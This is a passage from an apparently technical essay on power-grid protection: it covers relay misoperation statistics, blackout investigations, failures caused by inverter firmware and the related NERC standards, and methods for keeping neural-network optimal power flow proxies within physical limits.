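- Logic errors, which are mistakes in the programmed conditions linking a relay's inputs to its outputs, caused 4 per cent.
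- Design errors caused the remaining 4 per cent.

Relay failures and malfunctions are the other leading cause. The western figures for late 2025 are similar, with 17 misoperations from incorrect settings, 11 from relay failures and 10 from equipment that technicians had left in the wrong state.

A relay can work perfectly and still misoperate because its settings or logic are wrong. These two causes accounted for 30 per cent of misoperations in 2024, or about 325. Determinism does not prevent them, because a deterministic relay with a wrong setting will repeat its mistake every time the same conditions return, until someone changes the setting. NERC lists repeat misoperations on the same equipment, before owners had completed their corrective work, among the reasons for the increase in the north-east.

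Better procedures seem to help. The south-eastern region formed a task force to sort human errors into finer categories, and its members began to review how they produce relay settings. The region's misoperations from human error fell by 34 per cent in 2024, though NERC says it is too soon to credit the task force. In the upper Midwest, Bernhagen describes outreach to the companies responsible for about 80 per cent of the region's misoperations.

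Learned models might also reduce setting errors, the largest human cause of misoperations, without acting on the grid. By July 2026, a NERC working group was preparing a short paper on AI in protection systems, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026). The group had also discussed Electric Power Research Institute research on a tool that reads substation diagrams and develops relay settings. The tool would be advisory, and a conventional relay would still make the decision to trip. If the tool proposed a wrong reach, an engineer could catch the error before installation by recalculating the reach from the line's impedance.

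The published causes are still broad categories. The same working group plans its first annual analysis for late 2026, focusing on incorrect settings and relay failures. It also wants to make optional fields in the reporting form required and add more detailed choices, but the new form may not be in use before 2028.

### Remedial action schemes

Few separate statistics exist for remedial action schemes. PRC-004 excludes these schemes, so the continental misoperation rate does not cover them, and there seems to be no regular public count of their operations and failures. PRC-012-2 requires reviews of individual cases, but these do not produce a published rate.

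A rate would also be hard to interpret because many schemes operate rarely and each is designed for one place. Two correct operations in ten years are little evidence of how a scheme would perform in conditions it has not met. A count of misoperations would also leave out cases where a scheme did what its designers intended but harmed the wider grid. Blackout investigations provide better evidence of those cases.

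### August 2003: relays that tripped lines without faults

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Ontario. A joint inquiry by the two governments, the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force, published its final report in 2004. The events that matter for automatic control happened in this order:

1. At 14:14 the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, stopped working. The operators did not realise this, so they missed warnings about what followed.
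2. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines sagged into trees and short-circuited. None was loaded above its emergency rating. Relays tripped all three, correctly.
3. The power moved to the remaining lines. Many of the 138-kilovolt lines in the area overloaded and failed, and voltage around Cleveland and Akron fell.
4. At 16:05:57 a relay tripped the 345-kilovolt line between Sammis and Star. The line had no fault. Its high current and low voltage gave an impedance inside the relay's backup zone.
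5. The power shifted again, and backup zones tripped more lines without faults in Ohio and Michigan. By 16:13 the cascade was largely over.

The Task Force attributed the start of the blackout to overgrown trees, FirstEnergy's poor understanding of the state of its own grid, and inadequate support from the organisations that oversaw it, rather than to the relays. The loss of the Sammis–Star line turned a local problem into an uncontrolled cascade. The investigators' simulations suggested that disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the line tripped might have prevented the blackout. Afterward, the cascade soon moved too fast for operators to intervene.

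The relay at Sammis–Star operated according to its settings. Someone who knew those settings could have calculated beforehand that this combination of current and voltage would trip the line, but nobody had done so for the conditions of that afternoon.

The cause also led directly to a correction. NERC told owners to check that their relays would not trip at 150 per cent of a line's emergency current rating, with voltage at 85 per cent of normal and a 30-degree angle between voltage and current. For a 230-kilovolt line with a rating of 1,500 amperes, the impedance under those conditions is

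(0.85 × 230,000 ÷ √3) ÷ (1.5 × 1,500) ≈ 50 ohms

A backup zone that reached 60 ohms at that angle would fail the check. The engineer could shorten or reshape the zone to exclude heavy load, then calculate how much backup protection the next line would lose. Owners could apply the same formula to thousands of other relays, including those that had not yet tripped wrongly.

### September 2011: schemes that protected one place and harmed another

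On 8 September 2011 about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California lost power. Staff of FERC and NERC published their joint investigation in 2012. The whole sequence took eleven minutes:

1. At 15:27 a technician made a switching error at a substation in Arizona, and a 500-kilovolt line tripped. Under N-1 the grid should have survived this.
2. Power for the San Diego area moved to other routes, including the lower-voltage network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a neighbouring utility. In less than a minute, overload relays tripped transformers there. Their settings were only a little above the emergency ratings, which left operators almost no time to reduce the flow.
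3. More transformers, lines and generators tripped over the next ten minutes. San Diego drew more and more of its power from the north, through lines at the San Onofre nuclear plant.
4. Just before 15:38 a remedial action scheme disconnected generation near the Mexican border, and seconds later it opened a line into the Imperial network. Engineers had designed it to prevent overloads on that route. The loss of generation increased the flow from the north.
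5. The current at San Onofre then passed 8,000 amperes, the setting of a separate automatic scheme, which opened the lines between San Diego and the north. The area south of them had too little generation. Under-frequency load shedding operated but could not prevent the collapse.

Both schemes worked as designed, but the investigators found that the owners had not adequately studied how the schemes would affect the wider grid or coordinated them with neighbouring utilities. To find the problem, engineers needed a study in which one scheme's action changed the measurements that triggered the other. More hardware testing would not have exposed it. The periodic check for harmful interactions in PRC-012-2 covers this kind of failure.

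This weakens the claim that narrow scope makes a control safe. The scheme near the border had few inputs and a short list of actions, but its worst effect appeared on lines it did not monitor. By the earlier test for narrow scope, the engineers' list of worst effects was incomplete. Replacing either scheme with a learned model would not have completed that list, and would probably have made the interaction harder to study.

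### Tracing and correcting an error

Defenders of legacy automation can reply that all these errors were traceable. After a misoperation, an engineer can download the relay's record, compare it with the settings and find the incorrect setting or wiring. PRC-004 gives the owner 60 days after finding the cause to develop a corrective action plan or explain why corrective action is unnecessary or beyond its control. Corrections are typically small and specific, such as the documented wiring checks included in WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report Highlights and Trends* (2025).

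NERC also scores the severity of each misoperation from 0.3034 to 1.0, based on voltage, equipment type, kind of error and cause. An unknown cause raises the score, because an owner who does not know what went wrong is less able to prevent a repeat. Owners cannot trace every misoperation to a cause, and the repeat failures in the north-east show that even a known fault may stay in service for some time.

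If a neural network with fixed weights had tripped the Sammis–Star line in 2003 and its inputs had been recorded, engineers could have replayed them to reproduce the erroneous trip exactly, as they could with a relay. They could also have varied the current and voltage to find the values at which its decision changed.

An error by the network would have been harder to explain. The relay tripped because the impedance was below a particular setting. With the network, engineers might find that the training data contained few cases of heavy load at low voltage, which could well be the reason for the error. But this would remain a hypothesis until they retrained the network with more such cases and the error disappeared. Even then, they could not trace the error to one wrong number.

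Relays and neural networks differ most in how their errors are corrected. An engineer who shortens a relay's backup zone knows which impedances it will now respond to differently, and can work out which faults it will no longer cover. Retraining a neural network may change its response to inputs unrelated to the error. The owner would have to repeat the tests for the whole operating range, or prove that the old behaviour still held where it mattered. The owner could instead leave the network unchanged and add a fixed rule that blocks tripping in the load region. That correction would be as easy to understand as the relay's, because an engineer wrote it.

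When many sites use identical copies of a learned model, an error found in one copy is present in all of them, and a single tested update can correct them all. Relays, by contrast, have individual settings, which owners had to check line by line after the 2003 blackout. But until someone finds the error, the identical copies may fail together if a disturbance produces similar conditions at many sites. The relays that spread the 2003 blackout had this weakness too, because engineers had the same reason for giving many of them long backup zones.

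## Disturbance reports on inverters with proprietary firmware

Many copies of the same software have already failed together at large solar and wind plants. The plants' inverters respond to a fault within milliseconds, without anyone's approval, by following the manufacturer's proprietary firmware (software stored in the device). System operators connected thousands of megawatts of these plants without being able to read that firmware. Since 2016, investigators have traced a series of sudden losses of generation to the firmware, several of them larger than 1,000 megawatts.

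### What the firmware controls

Most inverters on the bulk grid are grid-following, which means they measure the grid's voltage and time their current to match it. To do this, code called a phase-locked loop continually estimates the voltage's frequency and phase angle (the point the voltage has reached in its cycle).

When a fault pulls the voltage down, the firmware suspends normal control and follows a separate set of rules for riding through the dip. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) describes three operating modes:

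- In **continuous operation**, the inverter keeps feeding current into the grid.
- In **momentary cessation**, it stays connected but stops feeding current, typically while voltage is below 90 or above 110 per cent of normal. It resumes after a short delay and ramps back up.
- After a **trip**, it stops and typically waits about five minutes before returning.

A conventional generator rides through a dip largely because of physical properties such as its heavy spinning rotor. An inverter's response depends much more on code and settings, so two plants with similar hardware can behave quite differently in the same fault.

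### Sealed simulation models

Planners simulate a plant's behaviour before it connects, using a model that the owner supplies. Conventionally, this is a positive-sequence model, which tracks the size and angle of the voltage but not the detailed shape of its wave. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) finds that such models lack the resolution to represent all the inverter controls that can trip a plant. An electromagnetic transient (EMT) model calculates the waveform in very small time steps and can include the manufacturer's actual control code.

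Manufacturers generally treat that code as a trade secret and supply the EMT model in compiled form. A planner can apply a voltage dip to the model and observe the current, but can't read the rules that connect the two. If the manufacturer has left a protective function out of the model, the planner may be unable to tell.

Tests on the real plant fill only part of this gap. The Australian Energy Market Operator's (AEMO) *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) explains that testing ride-through directly means causing a fault on the live grid, which is rarely acceptable. The main check is to wait for real faults and compare the recordings with the model. Before connection, AEMO simulates only a selection of cases, usually the deepest and longest voltage dips. These plants did not meet the earlier test for exhaustive study. Manufacturers may have studied their own devices thoroughly,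 but the organisations responsible for the grid had not.

### Blue Cut fire, 2016

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. Relays cleared all of them normally, but solar output dropped sharply after four of them. In the largest drop, a fault lasting about 42 milliseconds led plants across a wide area to cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, even though it had not disconnected any of them from the grid.

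About 700 megawatts of the loss came from inverters that measured a frequency below 57 hertz, although the real frequency never fell below 59.867. A fault can shift the phase of the voltage almost instantly, and a phase-locked loop may interpret this jump as a change in frequency:

apparent change in frequency = phase jump in degrees ÷ (360 × measuring time in seconds)

If the phase drops back by 12 degrees within 10 milliseconds, the frequency appears to fall by 12 ÷ (360 × 0.01), or about 3.3 hertz, so a 60-hertz grid would seem to be running at about 56.7 hertz. The inverters were set to trip after 10 milliseconds at 57 hertz or less.

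Manufacturers later replayed the recorded waveforms into their inverters, and one model again measured a frequency close to 57 hertz. The failure came partly from code that used an almost instantaneous reading and partly from a setting with no useful delay. The setting was based on a misreading of NERC's standard PRC-024-2, which listed "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz. Manufacturers took this as an instruction to trip, but it only marked the region where tripping was allowed. That model's manufacturer agreed to a five-second delay.

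Another 450 megawatts or so came from momentary cessation, which was working as designed. Some connection agreements explicitly allowed it, so this part of the failure came from missing or contradictory requirements. It was also harder to correct. At least one manufacturer said that 40 per cent of its installed inverters would need to be replaced or heavily modified to keep feeding current at low voltage.

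Once the local utility and California's system operator knew what to look for, they found more cases. NERC lists eleven between August 2016 and May 2017, including the four on the day of the fire.

### South Australia, 2016

Six weeks after the fire, on 28 September, tornadoes damaged three transmission lines in South Australia and caused six voltage dips within two minutes. The wind turbines could ride through any one of these dips, but many had a limit on how many they would ride through in a given period. Five wind farms had a limit of two dips in two minutes, and most of their turbines disconnected or cut output on the third. Three more had a limit of five and stopped on the sixth. The Waterloo wind farm had a limit of ten and kept running through all six.

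A ninth wind farm cut its output for a different reason, because its turbines dropped to zero power during a voltage dip and recovered slowly. Altogether, the nine farms lost 456 megawatts in less than seven seconds. Imports from the neighbouring state of Victoria surged until a protection scheme opened the connecting lines, cutting off about 900 of the 1,826 megawatts the region was using. Frequency then fell too fast for under-frequency load shedding, whose relays and breakers needed 150 to 250 milliseconds to act, and all 850,000 customers lost power.

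AEMO had not known about the limits on repeated dips. They were absent from the simulation models for every affected wind farm, and nobody had reported such a failure to AEMO before. AEMO's later simulations indicate that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had maintained their output.

The immediate cause was therefore a setting that was missing from an incomplete model. The performance standards also had no specific minimum that would have prevented the loss. AGL, a wind-farm operator, said its plants had performed as designed and had met the performance standards and their licence conditions.

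The correction was quick. AEMO first restricted the output of the affected wind farms and planned for losing several of them at once. Their owners then raised the limits, in some cases from five dips to 20, after confirming with the manufacturers that the turbines could tolerate more. The limits had protected the turbines from mechanical stress and overheating, but were stricter than necessary. On 3 March 2017, three severe faults occurred within two seconds, and the wind farms that had previously stopped on the third dip kept running.

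In the Parliament of South Australia (2017), the state's treasurer quoted an AEMO executive who said that generators had failed to ride through voltage dips "because of complex software control systems" in the March near miss, the 2016 blackout and earlier disturbances involving coal and gas plants. Gas generators were the problem in the near miss, so unfamiliar software can prevent ride-through in conventional plants too.

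A similar counting rule has since appeared on the demand side. Hargrave describes a line fault in the eastern United States where repeated attempts to re-energise the line caused six voltage dips. On the third dip, controls at about 60 data centres locked them onto backup generators until someone switched them back by hand, removing 1,151 megawatts of demand from the grid.

### Odessa, 2021 and 2022

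On 9 May 2021 a fault at a gas plant near Odessa, Texas, lasted no more than three cycles. Solar plants up to 200 miles away then reduced their output by 1,112 megawatts. NERC identified several causes, and the last column of the table lists the type of failure for each.

| Cause | Loss (MW) | What happened | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of synchronism | 389 | One manufacturer's inverters tripped on a phase jump of about 10 degrees | Code: a trip function the inverters did not need |
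| Overvoltage at the inverter | 269 | Inverters tripped on a voltage peak lasting milliseconds | Setting inside the inverter, which the NERC standard did not control |
| Momentary cessation | 153 | A plant-level controller slowed the recovery | Setting: a limit meant for normal operation |
| Overvoltage on plant feeders | 147 | Relays tripped without delay at 120 per cent of normal voltage | Setting: the owner could not say what the relays protected |
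| Underfrequency | 69 | Inverters and one relay tripped on brief low readings | Code and settings: poor measurement, or no delay |
| Unknown or not analysed | 85 | – | – |

The manufacturer whose inverters caused the largest loss said that other protective functions were enough to keep them safe. It was already shipping new inverters with the phase-jump trip switched off, but it removed the function from existing plants only when their owners asked.

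Most owners told NERC that they had taken no corrective action and planned none, and several said their plants had "operated as designed". Only one plant could supply waveforms from the inverters that had tripped, so some causes remained uncertain. Owners did not have to report these events the way they must report relay misoperations. Auditors checking compliance with the existing standard reviewed documents about a plant's settings, and a plant could pass the audit and still trip during a fault it should have survived.

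It happened again at the same location on 4 June 2022. Solar plants lost more than 1,700 megawatts, according to *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance*, a summary by the consultancy TRC. Conventional generators also tripped, and NERC's *Quick Reference Guide* gives the total loss as 2,555 megawatts. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022) notes that this was close to the largest loss the Texas grid is planned to withstand.

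The plant-by-plant list in ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022) shows how little had changed since 2021. Nine of the listed plants lost output in both years, and together they account for about 1,065 megawatts of the 2022 solar loss. One of them, which had added a unit, lost 21 megawatts in 2021 and 295 in 2022. Several others lost almost the same amount both times, including one that lost 205 megawatts and then 196.

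The largest cause in 2022, at 459 megawatts, was new to the Odessa reports. During the fault, a flaw in the inverters' control code drove the current above its rating, and the overcurrent protection then tripped them. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* describes a new algorithm that prevents this, which the developers had tested on real control hardware connected to a simulated grid. The manufacturer's staff had to visit the plant to install it, and again only the owners who asked for the update received it. The simulation models also needed updating because they still represented the old firmware.

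The problem also occurred outside Texas and in other years. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four similar events between March and June 2024, the largest of which caused a loss of 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind.

### Brazil, 2023, and Spain and Portugal, 2025

Brazil's blackout of 15 August 2023 is the clearest case of inaccurate power-plant models. A 500-kilovolt line in the north-east disconnected. Under the N-1 rule, the grid should have withstood the loss of a single line, but voltage collapsed nearby, the grid broke apart and roughly a third of national demand lost supply. ONS, the Brazilian system operator, concluded that wind and solar plants near the line had supported the voltage far less than their owners' models predicted. Operators had relied on those models to decide how much power the lines could safely carry.

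On 28 April 2025, a blackout cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal. The main weakness in the inverter controls was that Spanish rules did not require wind and solar plants to regulate voltage, although inverters can do this. The European expert panel that investigated found that these plants generally kept their reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output and did not adjust it when voltage rose. When a plant absorbing reactive power in this way reduces its output, it absorbs less, which pushes the voltage higher still.

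### Guidelines, alerts and Order 901

NERC began with advice, issuing alerts to the industry in 2017 and 2018 and detailed guidelines in 2018 and 2019. After Odessa, it found that plant owners mostly knew about the guidelines but had not followed them. In May 2025 it issued a highest-level alert on the performance and modelling of inverter-based resources.

FERC turned to mandatory rules in 2023, when its Order 901 directed NERC to write standards on data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and performance. The order cited twelve NERC reports on the behaviour of these plants. The table gives the standards' status in early October 2026, based on Hargrave and on a FERC order in the Federal Register (2026).

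| Standard | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-029-1 | Inverter-based plants must ride through specified disturbances | Effective date 1 October 2026 |
| PRC-030-1 | Owners must analyse unexpected losses of output and address the causes | Effective date 1 October 2026 |
| MOD-026-2 | Owners must supply verified and validated models, including EMT models for inverter-based plants | Approved by FERC, February 2026 |
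| MOD-033-3 | Planners must compare their grid models with real behaviour at least every 24 months | Approved by FERC, February 2026 |
| MOD-032-2, IRO-010-6, TOP-003-8 | Planners and operators must collect data on inverter-based plants | Approved by FERC, February 2026 |
| Planning and operational studies | The last group of standards under Order 901 | NERC's filing due in November 2026 |

The industry initially resisted these rules. The ride-through standard failed three ballots, the first with 25 per cent support, before passing with 78 per cent. The first draft of the event-analysis standard, which Hargrave compares to the standard for relay misoperations, received only 21 per cent support.

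MOD-026-2 distinguishes verification, which confirms that a model's structure and values match the equipment's documented design and settings, from validation, which compares the model's output with measurements. The South Australian models could have passed validation against every isolated dip on record while still lacking the limit on repeated dips. Careful verification might have caught the omission if the manufacturer's documents mentioned the limit.

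The standard also exempts owners of older plants from supplying an EMT model if the manufacturer no longer supports one for that plant. ERCOT and five other system operators objected that this shifts the burden to planners, who know less about the equipment. NERC replied that owners would have to build a model through costly tests that stress the plant and could endanger the grid, and that planners could use a generic model instead. FERC sided with NERC and expects the number of such plants to be limited. However, a generic model is unlikely to include an unusual protective function, which is the kind of detail AEMO was missing in 2016.

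### Permission and its price

Supporters of learned models can point out that grid operators have accepted control software they cannot read, and have mostly managed well enough. Wind and solar supplied 43 per cent of generation in Texas just before the 2021 Odessa fault, yet frequency fell only to about 59.8 hertz. Engineers found most of the causes, and many of the corrections were changes to a few settings. In South Australia, the new settings passed a severe test within six months. System operators needed to know how the plant would behave where it met the grid, which they could learn without reading the firmware.

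A sceptic would reply that the knowledge came from failures that put the grid's customers at risk. South Australia learned of the limits on its wind turbines when it lost power. Phase jumps caused the largest loss at Odessa in 2021, after NERC had already warned about them, and the standard requiring ride-through takes effect ten years after the Blue Cut fire. In the American events, reserves and other controls absorbed the loss and prevented blackouts. Everyone on the grid shared those margins, which nobody had set aside for testing inverters.

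The sceptic describes more accurately how inverters were admitted, but this doesn't show that they should have been kept out. Much of the damage arose because plants connected years before there were clear performance requirements, adequate recorders and a duty to investigate failures. A system operator could insist on all three before giving a learned model any authority. It could also cap the total capacity controlled by one version of the software, so that the capacity lost to a shared error would not exceed the loss it already plans for. AEMO did something similar when it restricted the wind farms' output until their settings had changed.

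Performance requirements, however, cover only the disturbances that someone thought to include. Before September 2016, the South Australian standards did not specifically cover six voltage dips in two minutes.

### Secret code and unreadable weights

The system operator cannot see how inverter firmware works because the manufacturer keeps the code secret. The manufacturer's own engineers can read the code, find the rule that trips the inverter at 57 hertz and add a delay. A neural network has no such rule to find, so publishing its weights would not explain its behaviour. The quick repairs after Blue Cut and in South Australia are therefore weak evidence that engineers could repair a learned model as easily.

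The manufacturer's advantage also fades with time. After Blue Cut, NERC heard that changing older inverters might require new staff to work out the original designs and rebuild dismantled test laboratories. Some manufacturers had gone out of business, so there may be nobody left who can readily explain the code in their inverters.

A learned model could be easier to study in one respect, because its developer could give the system operator an exact copy of the network, with fixed weights, and the software around it. The operator could then test the same program that would run on the grid. In South Australia, the program AEMO simulated lacked the function that mattered in the one the wind farms ran. Testing an exact copy would remove that gap between model and equipment, which also mattered in Brazil, though the operator would still have to choose the right disturbances to test.

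## Building physics and hard limits into learned models

Engineers need a reason to expect physically sensible output during disturbances that nobody thought to test, and a neural network fitted only to examples gives them none. Designers therefore try to build physics into the model. Most of this work is about dispatch, the choice of how much each generator should produce, and a smaller part is about controllers that react to measurements many times a minute.

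### Optimal power flow

In its linear form, the optimal power flow problem is to

minimise Σ cᵢpᵢ

subject to

- balance: Σ pᵢ = D
- generator limits: minᵢ ≤ pᵢ ≤ maxᵢ
- line limits: −Fₗ ≤ Σ Hₗₙ × (generation at n − demand at n) ≤ Fₗ

Here pᵢ is the output of generator i, cᵢ is its cost per megawatt-hour and D is total demand. A bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect. Hₗₙ is the share of each megawatt injected at bus n that flows along line l, and Fₗ is the most power that line l may carry.

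Suppose demand is 150 megawatts and two generators, A and B, can each produce up to 100. A costs $20 per megawatt-hour and B costs $30. If the lines don't limit the flow, the cheapest dispatch is 100 from A and 50 from B, at $3,500 an hour. If the line from A can carry only 80 megawatts, the cheapest dispatch is 80 from A and 70 from B, at $3,700 an hour.

The linear form assumes that every bus is at its normal voltage, that voltage angles differ little between neighbouring buses, and that lines have negligible resistance. It therefore has no losses, reactive power or voltage limits. Engineers call it DC optimal power flow, although the grid it describes carries alternating current (AC). The full AC form replaces the single balance condition with two equations at every bus:

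Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

P and Q are the net active and reactive power entering the grid at bus i, V is voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between buses i and j, and G and B come from the electrical properties of the lines. Voltages and reactive power now have limits too. Because the equations are nonlinear, a dispatch halfway between two permitted ones may not be permitted, and a solver can stop at a dispatch that is cheaper than any similar one but not the cheapest overall.

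A conventional solver starts its search again whenever demand changes. An optimisation proxy, a learned model that predicts the solution, skips the search. Suppose the proxy proposes 105 megawatts from generator A and 40 from generator B. That would put A 5 megawatts over its limit and leave total generation 5 megawatts short of demand.

### Penalties during training

The weakest way to deal with such errors is to penalise them during training. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a score such as

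score = prediction error + w × (limit violations + imbalance)

with w setting how much the violations count. This is the idea behind physics-informed neural networks, some of which also penalise departures from the mathematical conditions that an optimal dispatch satisfies. In an early version, *Predicting AC Optimal Power Flows* (2019), the penalty weights changed as training went on.

A penalty acts only during training, so it can't guarantee what the network returns afterwards. The network can still return 105 and 40, and it has no check that would catch the problem.

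*ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these networks with others on standard test grids of 30, 118 and 300 buses. A penalty cut a combined score for broken limits from 0.030 to 0.005 on the 118-bus grid in linear form, but the same kind of penalty raised the score from 0.451 to 0.686 on the 300-bus grid in AC form.

The networks did much worse under heavy load. When Liu and colleagues moved networks trained on typical conditions to a congested version of the 118-bus grid, the prediction error of an ordinary network in AC form rose from 0.3 to 87 per cent. The physics-informed networks' predictions violated limits about as badly as the ordinary network's. The test was somewhat unfair because it changed the grid's operating limits as well as its load, and none of the networks had information about the new limits. When demand varied more widely but the limits stayed the same,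 the median measure of error only doubled in AC form and tripled in linear form.

*Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (Afrin and Ardakanian, 2026) reports a similar collapse on a 14-bus grid. A physics-informed network trained on demand within 10 per cent of normal met every limit in 99.6 per cent of ordinary test cases, but in none of 1,000 cases with heavy load.

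### Solving for the remaining variables

Completion is a stronger method, in which the network predicts some of the variables and a conventional calculation works out the rest from the equations. In the example, if the network predicted only B's output of 40 megawatts, A would have to produce 110 to balance the grid. The balance would be exact, but A would be further over its limit than before. If the network predicted A's 105 instead, B would produce 45 and A would still be 5 over its limit.

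Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning for AC Optimal Power Flow with Fast Physics-Aware Layer*, apply completion to the AC form in three steps:

1. The network predicts the active power of every generator except one, and the voltage at every generator.
2. A power-flow solver finds the remaining voltages and angles from the AC equations.
3. A direct calculation gives the output of the last generator and the reactive power of all of them.

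This ensures that the AC equations hold to within the solver's tolerance if the solver finds a solution. With one of the network designs that Liu and colleagues tested, the solver found one in only 38 per cent of the 300-bus cases.

The penalty still only discourages broken limits and doesn't prevent them. On an 89-bus grid, the better version of the method from Zhang, Yu and colleagues satisfied every AC equation but broke an average of 2.2 of the 646 limits in each case. On a 189-bus grid, it broke only about one limit in 130 cases. For comparison, a network trained with penalties alone found dispatches for the 89-bus grid that seemed 44 per cent cheaper than the optimum because they violated the power balance, so no real grid could have followed them.

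### Correction steps

A correction step adjusts a dispatch that breaks a limit to reduce the violation. DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter introduced in 2021, combined completion with this step and became a standard baseline. It needs a lot of memory, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues could not run it on their 189-bus grid with the graphics card and settings they used.

Afrin and Ardakanian apply their correction after the network has made its prediction. A power-flow calculation shows what the proposed settings would do to the whole grid. If any limit fails, the program computes how the total violation would change with each setting, and moves the settings by

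change = −violation × slope ÷ slope²

This formula is for a single setting. In the completed example, B is at 40 megawatts and A is at 110, a violation of 10. Each extra megawatt from B reduces the violation by one, so the slope is −1 and the formula raises B by 10, leaving A at 100 and B at 50. One step is enough because the example is linear. With the AC equations, a step can fall short or overshoot, so the program recalculates the power flow and takes another step, up to 40 times.

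With this correction, all three networks that Afrin and Ardakanian tested met every limit in all 5,000 test cases, including the heavy-load cases where the physics-informed network had failed every time. This is a large improvement, but they acknowledge that it is not a guarantee, and it comes from one very small grid. A thousand successes in a row under heavy load could still occur with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At one dispatch every five minutes, that would be nearly one failure a day, so the program would still need a conventional method to fall back on.

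### Projection onto the permitted set

Projection replaces a forbidden dispatch with the nearest permitted one. For the proposal of 105 and 40 megawatts, the nearest dispatch that meets demand is 107.5 and 42.5, but this leaves A over its limit of 100. The nearest permitted dispatch is 100 from A and 50 from B.

Projection keeps the dispatch within every limit that defines the permitted set, whatever the network proposed, but the result can cost more than necessary. If generator A's price were $30 and B's were $20, projection would still return 100 from A and 50 from B, at $4,000 an hour. The cheapest dispatch, 50 from A and 100 from B, would cost $3,500.

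Projection in linear form is a routine calculation. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced violations almost to the limit of numerical precision on all three grids and kept them low under heavy load, when the networks failed without it. They attribute much of this to the projection itself, because it used the new limits.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2025) uses a repair that takes less computation. Its network can only output values within the generators' limits. Suppose it outputs 100 megawatts for A and 40 for B. Generation is 10 megawatts short, and the generators have 60 megawatts of unused capacity, all of it at B. The repair raises each generator's output by one sixth of its unused capacity, which adds nothing to A and 10 megawatts to B. The result is again 100 and 50.

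Their guarantee covers balance and generator limits but not line limits, which the program can exceed by adding a large penalty to the cost. If the line from A could carry only 80 megawatts, the repaired dispatch would overload it by 20 megawatts and still count as feasible. However, each prediction comes with a bound on how far its cost, including the penalty, exceeds the optimum. If the bound is too large, a conventional solver takes over.

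Projection is much harder in AC form, where finding the nearest permitted point can take about as much work as solving the original problem. Liu and colleagues tested a related method in which a solver repairs any prediction that breaks a limit. Every AC test case needed the repair, which took about 1.5 seconds per case on the 300-bus grid and failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) avoids searching for the nearest point. It starts from a dispatch known to be safely inside the limits and moves towards the network's proposal:

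answer = safe point + κ × (proposal − safe point)

If the safe point is 75 and 75 and the completed proposal is 105 and 45, the dispatch at κ = 0.5 is 90 and 60, which is permitted, but the dispatch at κ = 1 is not. The program repeatedly halves the interval between a value that works and one that doesn't, and approaches κ = 0.833, or 100 and 50. It keeps the last value that passed, so the answer is permitted even when the equations are nonlinear. The hard part is finding the safe point, and the method does this with a simpler set of limits that lies entirely inside the real ones.

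A reliable repair can also hide how poor the network's own outputs are. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) warns that a network trained with a projection layer may learn outputs that satisfy the constraints only after projection. Engineers should therefore record how often the repair changes the dispatch and by how much. A sudden increase in either could be an early sign that conditions no longer resemble those in training.

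### Speed and cost on test grids

Chen, Knueven and Jones (2026), in *A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF*, train a network to correct the linear DC solution so that it fits the AC equations. During training, an optimisation program moves each of the network's proposals towards the nearest AC solution, and the network learns to make that move smaller. Once trained, the network can run with only a power-flow solver. The table compares their results with those of the other methods.

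| Source and method | Buses | Broken limits | Cost gap | Speed against a conventional solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: projection, linear form | 30 to 300 | None beyond rounding | 0.1 to 0.6% | No comparison; 1 to 11 milliseconds per case |
| Klamkin and colleagues: repair with fallback, linear form | 1,354 to 9,241 | None for balance or generators; line overloads carry a price | At most 2%, guaranteed | About 1,100 to 2,200 times faster |
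| Zhang, Yu and colleagues: completion, AC form | 57 to 189 | 0 to 2.2 per case | 0.03 to 1.5% | 730 times faster at 118 buses, 1,244 at 189 |
| Chen and colleagues: corrected linear solution, AC form | 118 and 9,241 | Average violation around 0.0001 | Below 1% | 40 times faster |
| Afrin and Ardakanian: correction steps, AC form | 14 | None in 5,000 cases | 1 to 10% above the best of five solver runs | About 3 times faster |

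The speeds are not directly comparable. On a 118-bus grid, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 0.08 seconds for 1,000 cases, or 0.08 milliseconds per case. Liu and colleagues measured 11 milliseconds per case for an ordinary network on a grid of the same size, but they ran one case at a time and with a power-flow calculation on a conventional processor. Much of a claimed speed-up can therefore depend on the hardware and on whether the program handles cases in batches.

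A single dispatch may not need a proxy's extra speed. The conventional solver that Klamkin and colleagues used on their 9,241-bus grid would take 711 seconds to solve 240,000 cases if the work were spread perfectly over 24 processors. That is about 0.07 seconds per case on one processor, for a calculation that a real-time market might run every five minutes. The proxy is valuable when planners want to simulate 10,000 scenarios for the next day, which doesn't require giving it any authority over the grid. The argument for using proxies in live dispatch is stronger for the AC form on large grids, where solvers are slower and, as Chen and colleagues point out, less dependable.

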